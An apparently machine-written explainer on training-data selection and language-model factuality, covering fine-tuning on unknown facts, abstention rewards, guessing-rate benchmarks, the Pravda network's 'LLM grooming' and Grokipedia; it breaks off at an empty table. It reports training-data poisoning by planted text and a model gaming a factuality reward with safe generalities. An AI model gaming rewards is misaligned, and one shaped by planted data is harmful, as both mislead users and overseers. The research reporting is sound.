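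Labels also give some control over a model after training. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site above questions that test common sense, their model answered 60.9% correctly, compared with 53.6% when they used the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Scrambled addresses worked as well as real ones in training, which suggests that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same place.

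*Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match standard training on 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. A simple division into "verified" and "unverified" might be too crude. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with labels can do worse on short prompts, because they have learned to rely on the label to identify the kind of text.

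### Fluent models that know little

None of these losses has to affect a model's prose. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li used OpenAI's models to write a large collection of short stories in words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained only on these stories, wrote several paragraphs of consistent narrative in nearly perfect grammar. This kind of fluency doesn't require a web corpus or a large model. But a model trained only on children's stories can't write a natural, detailed answer about tax law, which is also part of the fluency that matters to users.

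How the text is written also affects learning. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained existing models on documents about invented events and then quizzed them. Structured lists of the facts improved the answers least, even though the models went through them more often than the longer news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about the same events. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly note that models trained on biographies with a single fixed wording can memorise them word for word yet answer almost no questions about them. A verified database would therefore make a poor corpus until someone rewrote it in varied prose. Language models can do the rewriting, but then their mistakes enter the verified core.

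Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to build a capable model from selected and synthetic text. The company's developers filtered web pages for educational value and had larger models write textbook-like passages and exercises. For the phi-3 models, they also removed true facts that were rare and useless for reasoning, to leave a small model more capacity to reason. In their report, they give the example of the result of a particular Premier League match, which they say might be good training data for a frontier model.

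The phi-4 report of December 2024 shows the outcome on three benchmarks. GPQA asks graduate-level science questions and MATH uses competition problems, while SimpleQA tests factual recall.

| Model | Parameters | GPQA | MATH | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 14 billion | 56.1% | 80.4% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 42.9% | 75.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 49.1% | 66.3% | 20.9% |
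| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 50.6% | 74.6% | 39.4% |

Phi-4 beat GPT-4o at science and mathematics but answered only a thirteenth as many SimpleQA questions correctly. Most of that gap probably comes from model size rather than the curated corpus, because Alibaba's Qwen model (second row) is the same size as Phi-4, learned from more text, and did almost as badly. Phi-4's score also reflects later training that taught it to decline questions. Before that training, it answered about 7% of the questions correctly and about 90% incorrectly. Afterwards, it declined about four fifths of the questions.

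Since then, better curation and training recipes have made small models much better at reasoning, but do not appear to have noticeably increased the number of obscure facts they store per parameter. Li compared 100 open-weight models by release date. On ordinary reasoning tests, a model typically matched one twice its size released about three and a half months earlier. If rare facts followed that trend, accuracy on Li's questions would rise by 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed size. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero.

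A curated corpus can also leave out common sense knowledge. The models in *LMEnt* (2025), trained only on Wikipedia, do well on tests of knowledge but poorly on tests of common sense, presumably because encyclopedias seldom state everyday facts, such as that people open umbrellas when it rains. A developer who kept only verified reference text would risk the same gap.

### Looking facts up instead

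If a small clean corpus can teach language and reasoning but not rare facts, the model could look up those facts. A program called a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and puts them in the prompt, so the model has to read the fact instead of remembering it.

As a best case, Kandpal and colleagues first gave models the Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. Accuracy rose greatly, most of all for rare facts, and questions with few relevant documents became easier than those with many. They then used a standard keyword search to pick three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question, and the models still did better than without help at every level of fact frequency. They estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on rare facts from memory alone.

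The search did somewhat worse on facts with few relevant documents, so retrieval reduces the penalty on rare facts but doesn't remove it. The test also favoured retrieval, because annotators had found the answers to its questions in Wikipedia. A real user may ask about something that no document in the collection covers.

*ExplicitLM* (2025) separates facts from ordinary language within the model itself. It stores facts in a memory bank filled only from Wikipedia, with entries chosen partly by checking them against other sources, and uses novels and web pages as examples of ordinary language. A developer can inspect and correct entries in the bank, which is impossible with facts spread over billions of parameters. But the rest of the model presumably still learns some facts from the web pages, including false ones.

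With retrieval, a checker has to judge only the few passages relevant to the question, whereas verifying a whole corpus means judging billions of claims, most of which no user will ever ask about. The checker can also use evidence that appeared after training, and the user can read the source. Corrections take effect as soon as someone edits the document.

But choosing the documents involves the same tradeoff between truth and coverage. A collection of only verified text still lacks rare facts that nobody has verified, and the best the model can do is decline to answer questions about them. If the collection is the open web, the model reads the same myths and planted claims that the developer kept out of its training data. It then has to judge them when it answers, which the models in *The SMeL Test* did unreliably.

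Narrowly trained models, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, may be worse at making that judgement than a model trained on the whole web, because they have little knowledge of their own to help them notice a mistake in a passage. That is another reason to keep accurate accounts of common falsehoods in a clean corpus.

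## Fine-tuning on verified answers: accuracy against detail

A developer could pretrain a model on ordinary web text and then fine-tune it on questions with verified answers, since checking a few thousand answers takes far less work than checking a whole corpus. The fine-tuning is meant to teach the model to give true answers, but it can make the model less accurate, even when every answer in the fine-tuning set is correct.

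### Answers that are new to the model

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested an old suspicion that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. They used one of Google's PaLM 2 models and questions about simple facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the facts.

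They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best moment, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and these had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its test accuracy was lower the more of them the set contained. A simple formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

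test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Learning an unknown fact therefore cost slightly more than learning a known one gained.

The damage was greatest when every training fact was new to the model, even though all the training answers were true. Between the best stopping point and the fiftieth pass, the model's accuracy on questions it had reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

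The proposed explanation is that when a model is trained on an answer that nothing it already knows supports, it can lower its loss only by producing an unsupported answer, and it then does the same on other questions. Consistent with this, the harm extended to kinds of question that were absent from the training set, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar finding by another group, that fine-tuned models respond to questions they can't answer by imitating the answers that went with unfamiliar training examples. It also describes another explanation, compatible with the first, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

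Fine-tuning worked best on half-known facts, those for which the model's most likely answer was right with some prompts and wrong with others. Training on these gave 43.6% test accuracy, compared with 40.5% for training only on the facts the model knew best, mainly because the model improved on other half-known facts. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has.

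Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know", in a training set where half the facts were unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Per 100 questions, the change reduced wrong answers from 57 to 22 and right answers from 43 to 36.

### Verified text against the model's own text

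Those results come from one model and very short answers. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman et al., 2025) tested longer answers from three chat models of about 7 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2. The models wrote biographies, summaries of books and films, and explanations of medical terms.

The researchers took their training text either from Wikipedia or from the model's own answers. A program split the text into single claims, and one of two filters removed the doubtful ones. The first filter compared each claim with the Wikipedia article. The second was a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal values whether a claim is true, much as a truth direction does. Another language model joined the remaining claims into a paragraph. If no claims remained, the training text was a refusal, such as an apology for not knowing much about the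 person.

The table shows Mistral's results on biographies. The numbers of true and false claims are approximate because they come from multiplying two averages, and they exclude responses in which the model declined to answer.

| Training text | Share of claims true | Claims per answer | True claims | False claims | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 18.7 | 44.4 | 1.2% |
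| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 32.2% |
| Own answers, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 27.6% |
| Own answers, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 29.3% |

The most accurate model was trained on text in which only 85.6% of the claims were true by the researchers' own check, compared with 100% in the text checked against Wikipedia. The 85.6% may be too low, because the checker agreed with human labels only 83% of the time and Wikipedia leaves out many true facts. The probe matched or beat the Wikipedia check in all nine combinations of model and subject, but the Wikipedia check was slightly better on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions.

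Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text sometimes made models worse than no fine-tuning. Llama 2's accuracy on plot summaries fell from 47.4% to 25.8%, and Gemma's from 28.7% to 21.4%. Mistral's score on TriviaQA fell from 68.3% to 44.2% after training on the reference answers. In six of the nine combinations, Wikipedia text did worse than randomly chosen claims from the model's own answers, many of which must have been false.

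Newman and colleagues suspect that, as in the PaLM experiment, the cause is that Wikipedia contains facts the model doesn't know. The best evidence is that using the probe to remove claims from the Wikipedia text raised accuracy by 6 to 30 percentage points in most cases. All of that text counted as true, so the probe must have helped by removing claims for some reason other than falsehood, such as their being unfamiliar to the model.

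Whether the training data is true still matters. When the model trained on its own answers, removing the claims the probe rejected gave 76.6% accuracy, while removing claims at random gave 53.4%. Training on familiar falsehoods also does harm, though in these experiments it often did less harm than training on unfamiliar truths.

### What the answers lose

Fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy from 29.6% to 76.6% but made its answers much shorter. Allowing for declined requests, the original model produces about 1,850 true claims and 4,390 false ones per 100 requests, while the best fine-tuned version produces about 570 true and 170 false. Fine-tuning reduced the number of false claims by 96% and the number of true claims by 69%.

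Part of this loss comes from the design of the experiment. The researchers found that the length of an answer affected its accuracy, so they cut all the training texts for each subject to the number of claims left by the strictest filter. The models learned to write briefly from these short examples. The shorter length also accounts for much of the gain in accuracy, since keeping claims at random raised Mistral's accuracy by 24 of the 47 points. A developer who kept longer texts might lose fewer true claims, but the study doesn't show how many false ones would return.

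The remaining claims were also vaguer. For George Washington, the probe accepted a statement that his mother remarried but rejected one that named his birthplace, although the Wikipedia check accepted it. Two annotators rated the detail of 100 biographies by the best Mistral version on a scale from 0 to 2, ignoring accuracy. The average was 0.95, and 17 answers were refusals. One full answer was "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work," which is presumably true but uninformative. The missing detail also makes the sentence less fluent.

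### Rewarding accurate answers

Another approach is to let the model write several answers and reinforce the more accurate ones. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used a program to compare the claims in each answer with Wikipedia, then trained the model to prefer the answer with the larger share of true claims. In Llama 2's biographies, the average number of true claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1, while the average number of false claims fell from 5.2 to 2.0. Its answers on medical conditions also contained more true claims and fewer false ones.

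So a model can become more accurate without giving less information, at least in favourable conditions. The biographies were of well-known people, about whom even a small model can get a fair amount right. The starting point was also weak, since Meta's chat version of the same model already gave 19.0 true claims and 6.4 false ones per biography. When the researchers applied their method to that version, it gave 19.9 true and 4.1 false, a smaller but still useful improvement.

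They also tried replacing Wikipedia with the model's own confidence, which they measured by turning each claim into a question and counting how often 20 sampled answers agreed. This cut Llama 2's false claims almost as much, to 2.1 per biography, but its true claims fell slightly, to 11.3. GPT-4 judged most answers from the Wikipedia-trained models less conversational than before, and some biographies no longer had events in order.

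In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a harsher rule with Qwen3-8B, a newer model. An answer earns one point if a checker finds no contradiction between it and relevant web pages, and zero otherwise. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model dropped was false. The model's average score on ten tests of other abilities, including mathematics and programming, stayed about the same.

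Under this rule, an empty or trivial answer gets the same reward as a detailed one. A separate penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour keeps the model informative. When the penalty was too weak, the model learned to give very short answers. Rewarding the share of claims that are true also reduced false claims, but the model could raise its reward by adding safe generalities or irrelevant facts. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

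Fine-tuning the model on the most accurate of eight answers it had written barely helped, lowering the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 60.9%. Even the best of the eight presumably still contained many errors. Training on a model's own text worked much better for Newman and colleagues, perhaps because they had deleted individual claims.

Rewards that don't target accuracy can reduce it. When Chen and colleagues rewarded overall quality, as judged by another language model, the share of false claims rose to 65.4%. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four older models on a general set of human preferences and found that TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 25% on average. Most of the fall came in the first step, in which the models learned to reproduce the preferred answers.

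### Rewards for declining to answer

The natural way to avoid a false answer to a short question is to decline, but the usual grading favours guessing. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead gave a model one point for a right answer, zero for declining and minus one for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions, which it answered without access to documents. For the third row, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the correct response if all 256 were wrong.

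| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown answers | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward only for right answers | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward that separates declining from errors | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers produced fewer right answers and more wrong ones than no fine-tuning. When the model could read retrieved documents, the same training slightly increased both right and wrong answers, perhaps because the documents often supplied the facts it lacked. The training also harmed unrelated skills. In a related test, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 83.0% to 16.3%. The version trained to say "I don't know" declined to answer 91.3% of the problems, while the version trained with the three-way reward solved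 84.6%.

The three-way reward converts most errors into refusals while losing few right answers, but the loss grows as a developer encourages more refusals. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for declining on one set of questions, this time with retrieved documents.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
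| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and 1.1 points of right ones. Raising it again to 0.5 removed fewer wrong answers (3.6 points) and more right ones (6.1 points), as we would expect if the model drops its worst guesses first. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

A model can decline more questions without losing knowledge. After Chen and colleagues' training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When told to give its best guess on every question, it was right 20.6% of the time, about the same as before training (20.2%).

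Fixed three-way rewards can also lead a model to decline every question, according to *KARL* (2026). The usual training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once every answer in the group is "I don't know", they all score the same and learning stops. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for declining cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers on medical multiple-choice questions from 32.5% to 10.3%, while the model declined 41.0% of the questions. The same reward made a 2-billion-parameter model from another family decline every question. On open-ended questions, the method failed because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

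Some researchers therefore adjust the reward to each question. *TIAR* (2026) rewards declining to answer when most of the model's attempts at a question fail and penalises it when most succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and starts from a reward of 1 − p for declining, where p is the model's estimated chance of being right. In both schemes the basic break-even point is still a 50% chance of being right. They strengthen the incentive on either side of it, which may help training, but a hospital that wanted answers only at 90% confidence would need a different rule. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents its theory as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors. Its proposed fix resembles a method that rewards correct answers and also scores the model's reported confidence, which would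 let the user decide how much confidence is enough.

### Letting the user set the balance

For longer answers, a user could state how accurate the text must be. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to follow such requests, such as one for a biography containing only information it is 90% confident in. To make training examples, they had the model write about 450 people and estimate the probability that each of its claims was true. They then removed claims one at a time, starting with the least certain, until the share of remaining claims that were true according to Wikipedia reached the target. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% produced up to ten versions of each biography, ranging from detailed but unreliable to short but accurate.

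After training, the model wrote more accurate biographies when given higher targets, which the original model did not do consistently. But most answers still missed the target. The table shows the share of answers that met it for 183 new people.

| Method | 80% target | 90% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about accuracy | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
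| Instruction and training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

An answer with no false claims also meets the 80% target, so someone who wanted a biography that was at least 80% true would do better to ask for 100%, which succeeds at least 23.6% of the time, than for 80%, which succeeds 18.7% of the time. Asking for higher accuracy does produce more accurate answers, but the percentage requested doesn't reliably predict how accurate the answer will be.

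Gong and colleagues report that, at a given level of accuracy, their trained model usually includes more claims than the original model given the same instruction, though they say the gap is not large. They count both true and false claims as information. They tested only biographies and one fairly old, small model, so a current model might follow such requests much better. The idea is still attractive because a novelist looking for ideas and a doctor checking a dose need different balances of accuracy and detail, and a fixed reward gives both the same balance.

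### Fitting the answers to the model

At this stage, training answers have to fit what the model has already learned as well as be true. A developer with a set of verified answers should check which of them the model can already produce, at least some of the time, and fine-tune on those. For the others, "I don't know" is a better training answer than the truth. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta took care to match the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining. New facts belong in pretraining, where they can appear many times in varied text, or in a collection of documents that the model can search.

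An answer set that suits one model may not suit another. A model with 700 billion parameters may be able to answer questions that one with 7 billion cannot, so labels made for the smaller model could teach the larger one to decline them. Labels can also go out of date during a single training run. When Wei and colleagues added fixed labels for unknown questions to their three-way reward, the results got slightly worse overall. They attribute this to changes in what the model could answer as training went on.

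This kind of fine-tuning also cannot supply facts that a model did not learn in pretraining. Newman and colleagues point out that a model with no information about a subject would learn to decline every question about it. They also warn that if pretraining text contains less about people of a particular gender or race, the model may refuse to write about those people more often. A strict filter on the pretraining corpus could therefore reduce coverage both by removing facts and by leading the fine-tuned model to decline questions about subjects it has only partly learned.

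## What deployed models show

Companies disclose little about how they train the chatbots that most people use. Google withheld the parameter count, architecture details and training methods of Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Any two commercial models may differ in pretraining text, size, fine-tuning, time spent reasoning and access to web search, so outsiders cannot attribute a difference in accuracy to data selection alone. They learn more from comparisons in which most of these factors probably stayed the same, such as those between successive models from one company or between two settings of a single model.

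### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It originally had 6,000 questions, drawn from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. A model's guessing rate, which the firm calls its hallucination rate, is

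wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

In other words, it is the share of the questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed.

Rates differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, in October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

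These figures do not rank models by reliability. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 40. Its guessing rate is 20%, because it answered 10 of the 50 questions it did not get right. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, the rate rises to 50% (10 of 20), although it makes as many errors as before.

Claude Fable 5.2 is a real example. On the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions). These figures imply a guessing rate of about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, but only about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original test, all but three of the models it tried were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

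The firm has published both accuracy and guessing rates for several models on the original version. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, which are rounded. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol is derived from the four-point gain that Artificial Analysis (2026) reports for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
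| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 23% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 92% | 38% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% | 18% |

Argon's rate was 15% on this version and 4% on the newer one, so figures from the two versions should not be mixed.

Argon and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same net score, 42 and 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Astra gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and the two differences almost cancel out because the score deducts one point per error. Argon would lead by about 20 points if the penalty were three points per error, and Astra would lead by 13 if there were no penalty.

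### Habits of answering and the corpus

The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the guessing rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy hardly changed. Wrong answers were replaced by refusals and partial answers, whereas correcting falsehoods in the pretraining text should have turned some of them into right answers. Wei and colleagues deliberately produced the same pattern by rewarding a small model for declining to answer, so training after pretraining is the most likely explanation for Gemini's change.

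GPT-6 Astra gave about 19 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.6 Sol but only four more right ones, so new knowledge can account for at most four of the 19. Better training text, a larger model, or more effective reasoning may each have contributed to those four.

The best evidence comes from Gemini 4 Carbon, which guesses on 11% of the questions it can't answer correctly at high reasoning effort and on 4% at medium effort. Both settings presumably run the same trained model, in which case the training data can't explain the difference.

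SimpleQA also separates guessing from knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini gave almost the same number of right answers, but their guessing rates were 33% and 99% respectively, calculated from September 2025 figures given by Kalai and colleagues.

A model can also have a low rate because it has learned very little. In September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the test, 1%. Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that a small model that has learned no Māori can simply reply that it can't answer when asked a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to work out whether it has learned enough.

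So the guessing rate reflects training for abstention far more than the truth of the pretraining text. It counts every wrong answer as a guess, including any that the model learned from a false page. The questions are also specialised, and few are likely to involve popular myths, so a developer could remove many myths from a corpus without changing a model's score on this test. Accuracy probably depends more on the corpus, since a model cannot recall facts that were missing from its training text, but it also depends on model size. It also understates how many questions a model could answer correctly if that model often abstains. Argon would have got some of its 42 unanswered questions right if it had guessed.

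There is little sign that developers have raised their scores by training on the questions. Some of the questions are public, and across 86 models the average net score on these differed from that on the private ones by only 0.2 points. Developers now have a reason to discourage guessing, because Artificial Analysis includes the guessing rate in its Intelligence Index, where it counts half as much as accuracy on the same questions.

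### Tracing errors back to the text

To find out whether a wrong answer came from a false page, researchers have to search the training data. Ravichander and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models to prompts in nine areas, including programming, scientific references and summaries. Software split each answer into single claims and checked them. The researchers then sorted the errors by what the training data contained:

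- The right fact was in the data, but the model still got it wrong.
- The data contained the falsehood, or a statement that is true only in a different context.
- The data contained neither, and the model made something up.

Removing false text can prevent only some of the errors in the middle group. The researchers found no single cause of hallucination. Some of the clearest matches with training text came from programming. When models wrote code that loaded nonexistent software packages, the package names often appeared in web text.

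Even such a match does not prove that the page was wrong. Programmers load their own private files by name, in much the same way as public packages. A page with such a line is correct, but the line fails when a model copies it into someone else's program. A fact-checker would have no reason to delete the page. Finding a phrase in a corpus also does not prove that the model learned it there, and Ravichander and colleagues list the difficulty of attributing errors to training data among the limits of their work. For most commercial models, outsiders have no corpus to search.

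True text can mislead a model in another way. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that a model links groups of words in a prompt to words in the answer, and that it hallucinates when a misleading link is stronger than the correct one. The researchers looked for words that kept producing the same error when they randomly varied the rest of the prompt. They used six areas from HALoGEN in which a program can check the answers. If this explanation is right, a model that has read thousands of accurate pages about one senator from Ohio might name that senator when someone asks about an obscure colleague from the same state. Deleting false text would not weaken that link, but adding text about the colleague might.

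### Propaganda sites and gaps in coverage

The best-known claim that false text on the web has changed chatbots' answers concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The tactic became known as "LLM grooming".

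A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims from Manchester and Bern. Of the answers, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

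Much of the gap may come from the questions. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion article, objects that NewsGuard did not release its prompts, that two thirds of the prompts were designed to provoke falsehoods or presented falsehoods as facts, and that NewsGuard counted some cautious replies as disinformation. If chatbots had repeated the stories in half of their answers to the leading prompts and never in answer to neutral ones, the overall figure would still have been 33%. That result would show something about how easily a user can lead a chatbot, but not how often ordinary users meet propaganda.

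Timing may also matter. Alyukov and colleagues' prompts included two stories from NewsGuard's test: that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social, and that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. Neither story led a chatbot to cite a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). In an informal test that the University of Technology Sydney (2025) published, ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checkers. By then, a search could find refutations of the stories. The low figure therefore does not show that NewsGuard's figure was wrong when published, and 13 prompts are too few to settle how common the problem is.

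Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite these sites when they find little else. Researchers call such a gap a data void, which *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes as a subject on which searches return few results from legitimate sources. Propagandists can also fill a void gradually. Lawfare describes how a false story passes through so many fringe outlets that it reaches search results, where a chatbot summarises it.

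These studies mostly concern live search, although much of the commentary refers to training data. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has usually just retrieved that page. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but it quotes NewsGuard as writing that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". The most recent stories in NewsGuard's test were weeks old, which is probably too recent for the models to have learned them in pretraining. Gemini 3 Pro's training data, for example, ended ten months before its release. Riddle reports that the sites are built to rank highly in search, and that Viginum, a French government agency, found links to them planted in Wikipedia articles.

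Training on the articles could still have an effect. If every article from 2024 entered a corpus as large as Essential-Web, which has 23.6 billion documents, they would make up about 0.015% of the documents. Graf and colleagues found that planted text could shift a base model's preferences at 0.001% of the tokens, although fine-tuning removed much of the effect. Someone could separate the effects of training and search by asking the same model the same questions with search on and off. If the falsehoods appeared only with search on, cleaner training data would not remove them, and the developer would have to change which sites the chatbot can retrieve or how it judges them.

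The harm from propaganda depends on how much reliable text covers the same subject. Suppose ten propaganda pages describe an event. If 10,000 reliable pages also describe it, the truth rate is 99.9% and the propaganda does little harm. If only two reliable pages do, the rate is 17%. Deleting the propaganda raises the rate to 100% in both cases, but in the second it leaves the model only two pages to learn from. Kandpal and colleagues found that models seldom learn a fact from so few. The model would then have to decline to answer questions about the event, or it might invent an answer. For it to learn the true answer, someone would have to publish more reliable reports of the event.

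## Company projects and laws that select data for truth

In principle, a language model could both write the missing accurate reports and delete false ones. Elon Musk proposed something similar on 20 June 2025 for Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. According to Business Today's *Too much garbage* (2025), Musk wrote that the next version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. His reason was that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). Musk also invited users of his social network X to submit "divisive facts", by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but, in his view, true.

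The plan was meant to make the corpus both more truthful and broader in coverage, but both goals depend on what Grok had already learned. Grok was presumably trained on the same kind of web text it was supposed to correct, so it would tend to keep any myths it had absorbed and repeat its own mistakes consistently across the corpus. Adding a missing fact would require another source.

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) describes Grok's training data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI carried out the retraining. But they can examine Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, which xAI launched on 27 October 2025.

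### From Wikipedia to Grokipedia

Musk promised that Grokipedia would aim for "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", which requires both coverage and accuracy. He said programmers told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete" (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of the 885,279 articles that Grokipedia had at launch. Grokipedia had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia articles received 69% of Wikipedia's page views that month. Grok had started with popular subjects, which other text already covers well. Of the downloaded articles, 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also contained copied passages, including one about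 an Indian power station that kept Wikipedia's typing error, "Commissioned on 1996".

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) measured accuracy on 1,000 of the most edited Wikipedia subjects that Grokipedia also covers. A language model extracted up to ten claims from each Grokipedia article and compared them with Wikipedia, then with selected other reference sites. The researchers did the same with articles that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had written without looking anything up.

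| Articles and evidence | Supported | Refuted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
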